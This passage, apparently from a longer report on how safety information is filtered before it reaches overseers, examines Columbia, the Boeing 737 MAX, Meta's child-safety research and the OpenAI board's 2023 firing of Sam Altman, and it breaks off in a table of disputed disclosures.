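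None of these requests took the official route, which ran through the engineers supporting mission control to the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight. The debris team sent its request through Rocha's department, partly because the mission managers had given the team little direction. As a result, managers saw the request as something engineers would like rather than something the mission needed. Hale and Austin had better contacts but had not asked Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team.

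When Austin told Ham about the calls, Ham tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the images. She asked several managers, who all said they had none. She did not ask the debris team, and has since said publicly that she did not know its members wanted images. NASA cancelled the request on 22 January, within 90 minutes of making it.

Ham had several reasons for not seeking images. Turning the shuttle for a photograph would have interrupted its experiments. Managers believed that earlier images had been poor, though nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the images could be. According to one person's notes, Ham also said that nothing could be done even if the images showed damage, but NASA had not studied a rescue or repair at the time. After the accident, at the Columbia board's request, NASA studied launching a second shuttle and patching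 the wing in orbit, and the board thought the crew might have returned safely.

The debris team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request, although the cancellation was partly a response to Hale's call. A United Space Alliance manager then told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". The engineers could not show such a need without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the images to find out. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", showed it to a colleague and never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. Other members of the team told investigators that they had feared ridicule, which deters people more than the ordinary discomfort of passing on bad news (the MUM effect).

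Safety staff did not provide another route for concerns to reach senior managers. NASA's most senior safety official heard about a possible request and deferred to the shuttle managers. The day after the cancellation, a NASA liaison officer emailed the military to ask that future requests go through official channels and to assure them that Columbia was in excellent shape. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February.

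### How a slide hid the uncertainty

The debris team estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which engineers had calibrated on pieces of debris no larger than 3 cubic inches. The team estimated that the foam that hit Columbia measured up to 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the size of the largest calibration piece. The analyst who ran the model had used it only twice before. Crater predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick, but the team set this result aside because the model had overestimated the damage from small pieces, although nobody had tested whether it did the same for large ones.

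The team presented its results on slides on 24 January. Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, later analysed the most important slide. Every statement on it was true, but the largest type was used for the reassuring title, which said that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the model overstated damage. The slide mentioned only near the bottom that the flight conditions were well outside the tests. The last line gave the two volumes, 1,920 and 3 cubic inches, and readers had to divide one by the other to see that the tests were almost irrelevant.

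An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the engineers supporting mission control, summarised the briefing for Ham's team without showing the slides. He said the tiles might have significant damage but the analysis did not indicate a burn-through, and added that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris. Ham restated this as no catastrophic damage, an example of uncertainty absorption, and nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes, which Ham signed, did not mention the debris.

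The engineers concluded that the foam strike did not threaten Columbia's flight, and on 27 January Rocha and several colleagues told a manager that they agreed. The managers therefore had no finding of danger to suppress. The engineers had concentrated on the tiles, but the fatal hole was in the hard carbon panels along the wing's front edge. Even a perfect summary of their analysis would have reassured Ham. She lacked both a clear account of how little the analysis could establish and the photograph that would have made the analysis unnecessary.

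### An independent technical authority

After Challenger, a presidential commission, the Rogers Commission, recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. The agency created an office at headquarters in 1986, but it lacked that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still got most of their money from the programmes they checked. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits government agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA had no independent and effective safety organisation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same arrangement thirteen years later. Programmes were "buying" safety work from their own inspectors, and one official at the Johnson Space Center advised the shuttle manager on safety while also reviewing that work for headquarters.

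The Columbia board based its remedy on organisations that ran dangerous technology with fewer accidents. The US Navy's reactor programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The engineers who control its technical requirements, and decide whether anyone may depart from them, are independent of the people who manage cost and schedule. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets had a failure rate of 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches, although the rockets and their cargoes may have differed in other ways.

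The board therefore proposed an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would set the technical requirements and have sole power to waive them, and headquarters would fund it rather than the shuttle programme. A manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would have to ask for a waiver, so somebody outside the programme would learn of the fault. Under this system Mulloy could not have waived his own O-ring constraint six times without his superiors' knowledge. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, a decision that managers had made themselves when they downgraded the foam loss in 2002.

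Separate funding gives independent engineers one less reason to agree with the programme, but it does not stop them from getting used to a fault. The debris team's engineers were not the ones worrying about the launch schedule, but they still judged the foam strike safe. An authority staffed by similar people might have granted waivers for foam as readily as the managers did.

NASA initially gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists called technical warrant holders. Within a few years it moved much of this work to the engineering departments of its field centres and set up parallel authorities for safety and for crew health. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and overruled them, partly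 because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station. Discovery's safe flight the next month doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but unlike Moore and Aldrich, he knew about the dispute when he made his decision.

NASA did not keep these roles separate everywhere. In *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that some officials with technical authority in the programme building NASA's new Moon rocket and crew capsule were also responsible for cost and schedule. It recommended that NASA stop combining the two jobs.

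## The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Boeing's managers answered to a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and to a board of directors. Facts about the software involved in both crashes reached some FAA offices but not others. According to a shareholder lawsuit, the directors had no regular way of learning about the safety of any Boeing aircraft.

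### How MCAS became more powerful

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

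*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, traces the danger back to 2012. That November a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.

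Boeing had a strong financial reason not to draw attention to the software. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under a contract signed in December 2011, it would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more. According to the minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013, emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system instead.

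On 30 March 2016 the MAX programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign of MCAS. Boeing gave the system more power at low speed so that the MAX would meet FAA requirements for behaviour near a stall. The change raised the maximum stabiliser movement in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Boeing did not reassess what would happen if the stronger version failed.

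Teal told the committee's staff that he had approved the change without knowing that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to react. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally worked for him. If his account is true, important information about MCAS had failed to reach even the chief project engineer, well below the board. A director who questioned Teal that spring could have received an honest but badly incomplete answer.

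### What the FAA's offices knew

Hours after the two managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who granted the request did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House report leaves open whether anyone at Boeing coordinated the two steps.

The criminal case concerned the report in which the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group sets out how much training pilots need to move from one model to another. In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about MCAS through misleading statements, half-truths and omissions. The agreement also records that other Boeing employees disclosed the software's wider scope to different FAA staff, who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy. The group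 setting the training requirements therefore lacked information that another part of the FAA had. The House report similarly blames poor communication among the agency's offices.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, appears to have been badly informed himself. In November 2016 he encountered MCAS at low speed in a simulator and messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. In January 2017 a Boeing employee emailed the training group asking it to delete MCAS from its report. The reason given, according to the charge the US Department of Justice later filed against Boeing, was that the software operated "way outside the normal operating envelope". That description had been much more accurate before the redesign. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

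Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat.

According to Inside Defense, Boeing publicly attributed the offence in the 2021 agreement to two former employees' intentional failure to inform the training group. Prosecutors largely agreed, finding that the misconduct was neither pervasive nor facilitated by senior management. The House report describes a much wider "culture of concealment", but it also includes omissions that broke no rule. Prosecutors had to consider who intended to deceive the FAA, but a company can leave its regulator badly informed even if few of its employees intend to.

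According to Fortune (2024), the Lion Air pilots did not know about the software, while the Ethiopian Airlines pilots knew about it but still could not control the plane. Better information for pilots would therefore not necessarily have prevented the second crash. The FAA needed the information early enough to demand a safer design.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA delegates much of its checking to the manufacturers it regulates. Under delegated certification, some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check for the FAA whether designs meet its requirements, while Boeing continues to pay them. In principle they should give the FAA unusually good information, since they sit in the company's meetings and understand its designs.

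The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in which authorised representatives on the MAX programme failed to represent the FAA's interests. One agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. At least four knew about the ten-second simulator result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The interviews about silence at work showed the same pattern, in which several people knew about a problem and none of them raised it. The simulator result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing said that it had found no record of sharing these documents with the FAA, and that no rule had required it to.

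Representatives raised some concerns within the company. In 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could activate MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight on which the software had worked against the pilot, another worried about the effect of faulty sensor readings. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concern, and the representative did not take it to the FAA. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he did not think so, although a pilot who fought the software could end up with the stabiliser far out of position. Pilots on both fatal flights later struggled with this problem.

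These representatives could have gone to the regulator but did not, possibly in part because of pressure. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. But the representative who raised the sensor problem may have just accepted his colleagues' judgment. At NASA, Lawrence Mulloy treated the O-ring dispute as resolved once Thiokol's managers approved the launch. If the representative did the same, protecting him from retaliation would not have been enough, and the FAA would also have had to require him to report disputed safety questions even after Boeing considered them settled.

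Another case involved a warning light that was supposed to alert pilots when the MAX's two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault, and the manual it had given Lion Air two months earlier described the alert as if it worked. Boeing blamed its software supplier, but Boeing had tested and approved the software itself in 2015. The FAA's acting head later said that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to supply a working one because it was part of the approved design.

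The FAA also had trouble acting on what its own experts knew. In a 2020 draft survey of its safety staff, 49% of respondents believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report them. The House report describes FAA managers overruling technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including the design details and failure modes of any system that changes an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. This removes much of Boeing's defence that no rule required it to share its MCAS documents. Because the duty covers a named kind of system, the FAA can notice when an analysis is missing, as it could with a fixed list of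 required reports. The act also gave the FAA a say in who serves as an authorised representative, barred managers from interfering with representatives' work, and extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

### The board's duty to have a reporting system

Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, as are many other large American companies, including Anthropic. Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, with any money going to the company. In a 1996 ruling about a health-care company called Caremark, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure the company has a system for reporting important information to them. In 2006 the state's Supreme Court said directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up any such system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore the information it provides.

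William Allen, the judge who decided *Caremark*, called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on. Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, and carelessness is not enough. Even a flawed system usually protects the directors, because it shows that they tried. Shareholders must also set out detailed facts before they can question any witnesses. They get these facts mainly by using their right to inspect company records, such as the minutes of board meetings.

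Shareholders of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries used those records successfully. In 2015, listeria bacteria contaminated the company's products and three people died. Managers had known for years that inspectors and the company's own tests were finding problems in its plants. But the board's minutes recorded no regular discussion of food safety, and no board committee was responsible for it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. The company pointed out that it had followed food-safety rules and that managers had reported to the board on operations, but the court replied that neither fact showed that the board itself had tried to monitor the most important risk for a company that made only food.

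### The Boeing ruling

On 7 September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the ruling as one of a series of recent cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a product-safety disaster. According to the complaint, no board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety before the crashes, and no committee's charter mentioned it. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on finance. The board did not discuss aircraft safety regularly, and no procedure required managers to report on it. Managers chose when to report and what to include, and their reports contained mostly favourable or strategic information. Employees had no established way to take a safety concern to the directors.

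Nobody had asked managers for safety reports, so much of the information could have been lost through routine choices about what to tell the board, without managers hiding specific warnings. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, emailed the 737's general manager that production pressure was harming quality and that he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. Pierson waited five weeks for a meeting. He testified that when he told the manager the military would stop work over such problems, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. The complaint could have stopped with the manager without anyone deciding to keep it from the directors.

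Zurn also allowed a claim about the months after the Lion Air crash, based on the second kind of *Caremark* breach, in which directors consciously ignore a warning. The complaint alleged that the directors treated the crash largely as a public relations problem and accepted the assurances of the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, that the MAX was safe. The board first discussed the crash nearly four weeks later, on an optional telephone call. Newspapers had reported on MCAS by then, so the directors no longer depended on management to learn that it existed.

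Zurn was deciding whether the case should continue, so the ruling did not establish that any of this happened. At that stage, a Delaware judge accepts the shareholders' specific allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in their favour. The shareholders' account had more support than most complaints because they had obtained a very large set of Boeing's records. But no director testified, and the directors denied wrongdoing. Zurn dismissed the claim against Boeing's executives.

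Two months later the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson who could hear concerns from employees doing the FAA's work. The ombudsperson is probably more useful for reducing filtering, because even a director with that experience would still depend on the papers that managers sent.

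*Caremark* gives directors a good reason to put safety on the agenda but less reason to check the quality of what they hear. If a safety committee of Boeing's board had received a reassuring presentation every quarter, the shareholders would have found it much harder to show bad faith, even if the presentations left out MCAS. The Court of Chancery filled part of this gap in a 2023 case about McDonald's, when it held that executives also have a duty of oversight, including a duty to report serious warning signs upward. Liability for breaching that duty also requires bad faith, so it does little about an executive who sincerely thinks the problem is minor.

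### Whether the new channels worked

By January 2021 Boeing had created a permanent board committee for aerospace safety and a central safety organisation, and all its engineers reported through the chief engineer instead of the business units. This new reporting line had a similar purpose to NASA's independent technical authority. The US Department of Justice cited these reforms when it decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor. Boeing agreed to report on its own compliance for three years instead.

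It also agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for victims' families. Payments Boeing had already made to airlines counted towards their share. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, which was Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain would not deter a company that expected even a small chance of escaping detection, although the other payments and lost business made the crashes cost Boeing far more than the training would have.

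The 2020 act also required a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024 that it had found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees. Boeing had several channels for reporting safety concerns, and some employees did not know which one to use. Many preferred to tell their own manager, and some doubted that the formal channels would protect them from retaliation. Concerns raised with a manager go back into the ordinary chain of command, where Pierson's concerns had stopped. The panel thought that a reorganisation had made it harder for managers to interfere with employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, but managers could still punish them through pay and layoff rankings. Boeing acknowledged that it had more work to do.

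The panel was already at work on 5 January 2024, when a plug covering an unused door opening blew out of a MAX in flight, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the prosecutors ended. In May the US Department of Justice found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the department's public record of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The department later added that Boeing had not sufficiently integrated its ethics and compliance programme with its safety and quality programmes. An employee who knew that someone was misleading the FAA about a safety problem could therefore find that neither reporting system covered it. Boeing maintained that it had honoured the agreement.

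In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor, but in December the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor. In May 2025 the prosecutors agreed not to prosecute, and Boeing agreed to hire a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he did not think the agreement did enough to keep passengers safe. A week later some of the victims' families asked a federal appeals court to intervene, and the court scheduled written arguments into January 2026.

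## Meta's research on harm to users

At NASA and Boeing, engineers found evidence of a danger before anyone filtered it. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and sells virtual-reality (VR) headsets, say company lawyers intervened earlier, while staff were still deciding what to ask. If the researchers are right, some evidence that might have worried a director or a regulator was never produced.

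### Rules for sensitive research

In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers. Six weeks later Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics, according to aggregoctt's *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, which summarises reporting by The Washington Post. To limit risk, the company suggested that researchers either involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect their communications, or write up findings vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal".

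In September 2025, six current and former employees gave Congress documents about these rules. A letter from senators of both parties, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review before any research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders or bullying. Researchers were not to ask teenagers anything that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. Meta's legal staff reportedly gave reasons that included avoiding "actual knowledge" that children were using the platform.

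Two former researchers testified to a Senate subcommittee that month. Sattizahn (2025) recounts in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that researchers in sensitive areas had to clear their plans, data and reports with an assigned lawyer at every stage. In one of his surveys, 44% of VR users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. The most common complaint was rudeness (39%), but 14% reported physical sexual advances. He says Meta then removed his questions about psychological harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also alleges that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could deny knowing about them.

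Cayce Savage led research on children's safety in VR. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she describes a "legal counterpart" who decided what she could study, and says she was told not to investigate the kinds of harm children experienced. Meta said in 2023 that it had no record of large numbers of underage VR users. Savage says this was because it had deliberately not collected the data. If Meta had acknowledged those children, a US children's privacy law would have obliged it to remove them.

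The most serious allegation concerns an interview in Germany in April 2023. LeadingAge Ohio's *Employees Say Meta Suppressed Research on Child Safety* (2025), quoting the opening of The Washington Post's account, says a mother told Meta's researchers that she did not let her sons talk to strangers in VR. Her teenage son then said that adults had repeatedly propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn says his supervisor ordered the recording deleted, and the final report left the allegation out, according to PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025). Meta pointed to privacy law, which restricts collecting children's data without a parent's consent. The researchers say the mother had consented and signed a contract, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly suppressed research about how dangerous its VR headsets are* (2025).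 Privacy law might explain deleting the recording, but it would not prevent the report from including the family's account without names.

Meta spokesperson Dani Lever accused the whistleblowers of choosing examples to fit "a predetermined and false narrative". According to TechYes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*, Lever said the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues related to its VR division, including youth safety. Meta also denied any blanket ban on research about children under 13. Savage (2025) calls this denial untruthful in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. In his written answers, Sattizahn (2025) points to sworn declarations from all six whistleblowers, along with thousands of pages of documents.

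The 180 studies and Sattizahn's survey are good evidence that Meta did not stop this research altogether. But the number of approvals doesn't show how many proposals the lawyers refused, or which questions they cut from the studies they approved. The senators asked Meta for records of both, including the reasons for each rejection or change.

### The study of leaving Facebook

American school districts that sued Meta and other social media companies made separate allegations in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief unsealed that November. The brief quotes internal documents selected by Meta's opponents, most of which were not public at the time.

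In late 2019 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to design an experiment called Project Mercury. The plan was to ask a random group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using them. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result.

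Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told The National (*Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, 2025) that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. LegalReader quotes him as saying that the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome "expectation effects", and that it could not. This is a reasonable scientific objection, because people know when they have stopped using Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do.

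Some of Meta's staff were unconvinced. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that an unpublished bad result, if it leaked, would make Meta look like the tobacco companies. A flawed pilot can justify redesigning a study or reporting the result with a warning about its weakness, but it is harder to see why it would justify telling nobody outside the company.

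In December 2020 senators asked whether Facebook could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and the company answered "No". The districts call this a lie. The pilot alone does not prove that, because the brief says only that its participants stopped using Facebook, not that they were teenage girls. But the senators would surely have wanted to know about the pilot, and the narrow wording of their question made it easy to leave out.

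### What top executives knew

Some findings did reach the top of the company. In 2018 researchers surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use", such as losing control over their time on the site. According to the districts' brief, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, received the results, which showed that 3.1% of users had severe problems and 55% had mild ones. Meta then published research giving 3.1% as an "upper bound" for problematic use. A larger international survey in 2019 put the figure at 12.5%, but Meta did not publish that result.

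Meta's public reports put the "upper limit" of content that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm at 0.05%. In a 2021 internal survey of nearly 250,000 users, 6.7% said they had come across self-harm or suicide on the platform in a given week. Both figures can be accurate, because the first is a share of content and the second is a share of users. If 0.05% of the posts people see break the rules, and those posts are spread evenly, someone who views 139 posts in a week has a 6.7% chance of seeing at least one that does. A regulator who received only the first figure would probably have underestimated how many teenagers were affected.

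Other warnings drew less interest. In 2017 an intern emailed Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed and now runs Instagram, asking to discuss his findings. Mosseri did not meet him, and later testified that he couldn't meet every intern who contacted him. Arturo Béjar, a former employee, testified that Meta put engagement and growth ahead of safety and well-being. Stone rejected the districts' case as "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" and called Meta's safety work "broadly effective".

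### How privilege can hide research

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court when they were made for the purpose of legal advice. It exists so that clients will speak frankly, which gives lawyers a chance to talk them out of breaking the law. An executive who feared that questions to a lawyer would become evidence might not ask whether a product was legal.

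A lawyer's comments on a draft of research can be privileged, and so can messages in which researchers repeat those comments to each other, but the research itself does not become privileged just because a lawyer has read it. When a regulator asks for documents, the company can withhold the privileged comments and messages and list them in a privilege log, which describes each document without revealing the advice. The regulator then has to persuade a judge that the claim of privilege is wrong, usually without having read the document. According to King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege*, agencies and state regulators may honour claims of privilege. Congress maintains that these claims do not bind it, although its committees usually respect them.

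Legal privilege belongs to the company, so it does not justify keeping research from its own directors. But lawyers can still change what executives and directors see by editing a report before it reaches them.

Courts examined both problems in a dispute over four sets of messages between Meta researchers, written in 2022 and 2023, when Meta already faced lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Meta had given the messages to the District of Columbia, which was suing it, and then reclaimed them as privileged. The District could therefore argue from memory about their contents, which a regulator with only a privilege log could not have done.

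On 23 October 2025 Judge Williams ruled for the District. *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes lawyers advising researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work. Two sets of messages concerned advice to cut material showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators might use it. The fourth set concerned a presentation about teenagers' exposure to harmful content, intended for Meta's executives.

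Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime, a fraud or certain other misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had done so, but did not decide whether it had. Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said it had not deleted any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

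Two courts in California considered the same messages in 2026 and refused to apply the exception. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains that the federal court found nobody had destroyed evidence, because Meta still had the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice. Meta had never made some of the proposed changes, though it had changed the executives' presentation. The court ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions, which let the plaintiffs see what had changed, though not the advice behind the changes.

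The state court in Los Angeles ruled more explicitly that lawyers' advice on which research to do, how to describe it and whether to publish it stays privileged unless someone destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, defend this position in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). Lawyers routinely warn employees not to present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, and the groups argue that companies will seek less advice if such warnings can become evidence.

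The District's highest court let Williams's order stand on 16 July 2026, 11 months after the District had asked for the ruling. This was not a full endorsement of the order because, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out a finding that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud.

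The California approach protects honest editing and makes destroying a report risky. But it also protects a lawyer who advises against doing a study at all, and if the study is never done, there are no earlier versions for a court to order the company to produce.

### The 2026 verdicts and settlements

On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators. The next day a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child, holding Meta responsible for 70% and Google for the rest. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that this was the first jury to treat social media apps as defective products. Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta said that teenagers' mental health could not be linked to a single app. New Mexico later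 won a further $567 million and an order for new safety measures.

In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta will pay $12.7 billion over ten years, and the other $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube making comparable deals, according to Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026). Florida and New Mexico did not join. The deal ended a federal trial in its second week, before Zuckerberg's likely testimony and without a verdict on what Meta's executives had known.

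Meta also settled with two teenagers in October, around the start of a second Los Angeles trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). That month, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case over misleading users about privacy and hate speech. Meta said it would appeal. Thousands of other claims over harm to young users were still pending.

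### The incentive not to look

Much of the case against Meta rested on the company's own research. The National observed that the school districts' allegations against the other companies were generally less detailed. One possible reason is that Meta had studied its users more. A competitor might conclude that it is safer to do less research on its users.

Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a product does $100 million of harm, which a $60 million change would prevent. If the company never investigates, injured users have little evidence and win one time in four, so the company's expected cost is $7.5 million. If it investigates and fixes any problem, its expected cost is $18 million plus the cost of the study. If it investigates and ignores a bad result, the written finding helps users win three times in four, and its expected cost is $22.5 million.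 Not investigating is cheapest for the company, even though it leaves users with an expected $30 million of harm.

The answer changes if courts punish a failure to investigate as heavily as an ignored finding. Not investigating would then also cost $22.5 million, and the company would save money by investigating as long as the study cost less than $4.5 million. Negligence law gives companies some of this incentive, because they can be held responsible for dangers they should have known about. But it is hard to prove what a study would have found, and rules that depend on "actual knowledge" reward a company for not finding out.

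AI companies face a similar choice when a test might oblige them to delay a release. Skipping a study isn't strictly filtering, because nobody lower in the organization knows the answer either, but it leaves the overseer just as uninformed and with no hidden report to discover. Requiring a study by a fixed date helps only if the overseer also sees the study's questions, since a company could comply with a survey that leaves out the important ones.

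Whistleblowers can only partly make up for missing research. Savage could tell the senators what she had seen and what parents had reported, but not what percentage of children in VR had experienced these harms because, she said, Meta had not allowed her to do the research.

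## OpenAI's board and the firing of Sam Altman

At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, the disputed step was between the chief executive and the board, not between researchers and company lawyers as at Meta. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees and investors objected, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

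Most of the detail came out later. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024, and several of the people involved testified under oath before or during the trial in spring 2026. Journalists added documents and anonymous accounts. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous remark, because witnesses are questioned by the other side and can be prosecuted for lying. But several of these witnesses had reasons to criticise Altman or to protect OpenAI.

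### A board that relied on its chief executive

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Natasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, said in video testimony to a jury that this structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

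Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were directors. The other four were McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Of these four, only Sutskever worked at the company. In his sworn deposition of October 2025, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI about as often as the board met. He believed that Toner lived in Washington for at least part of her time as a director.

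OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, ran a joint panel called the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. It was not a board of directors. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to a live account of the trial by Lopatto (2026). When a review process is loosely run, an executive can make an honest mistake about what the panel has approved, and an outside director has trouble telling that mistake from a misleading statement.

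### What directors say they were not told

Former directors say there were at least four gaps or errors in what Altman told them before the autumn of 2023. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

| When | What directors say they did not know | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI was about to launch ChatGPT | Sworn testimony and a named recollection |
| Winter 2022 | The safety panel had approved only one of three GPT-4 features | Approval documents, as journalists and insiders describe them |
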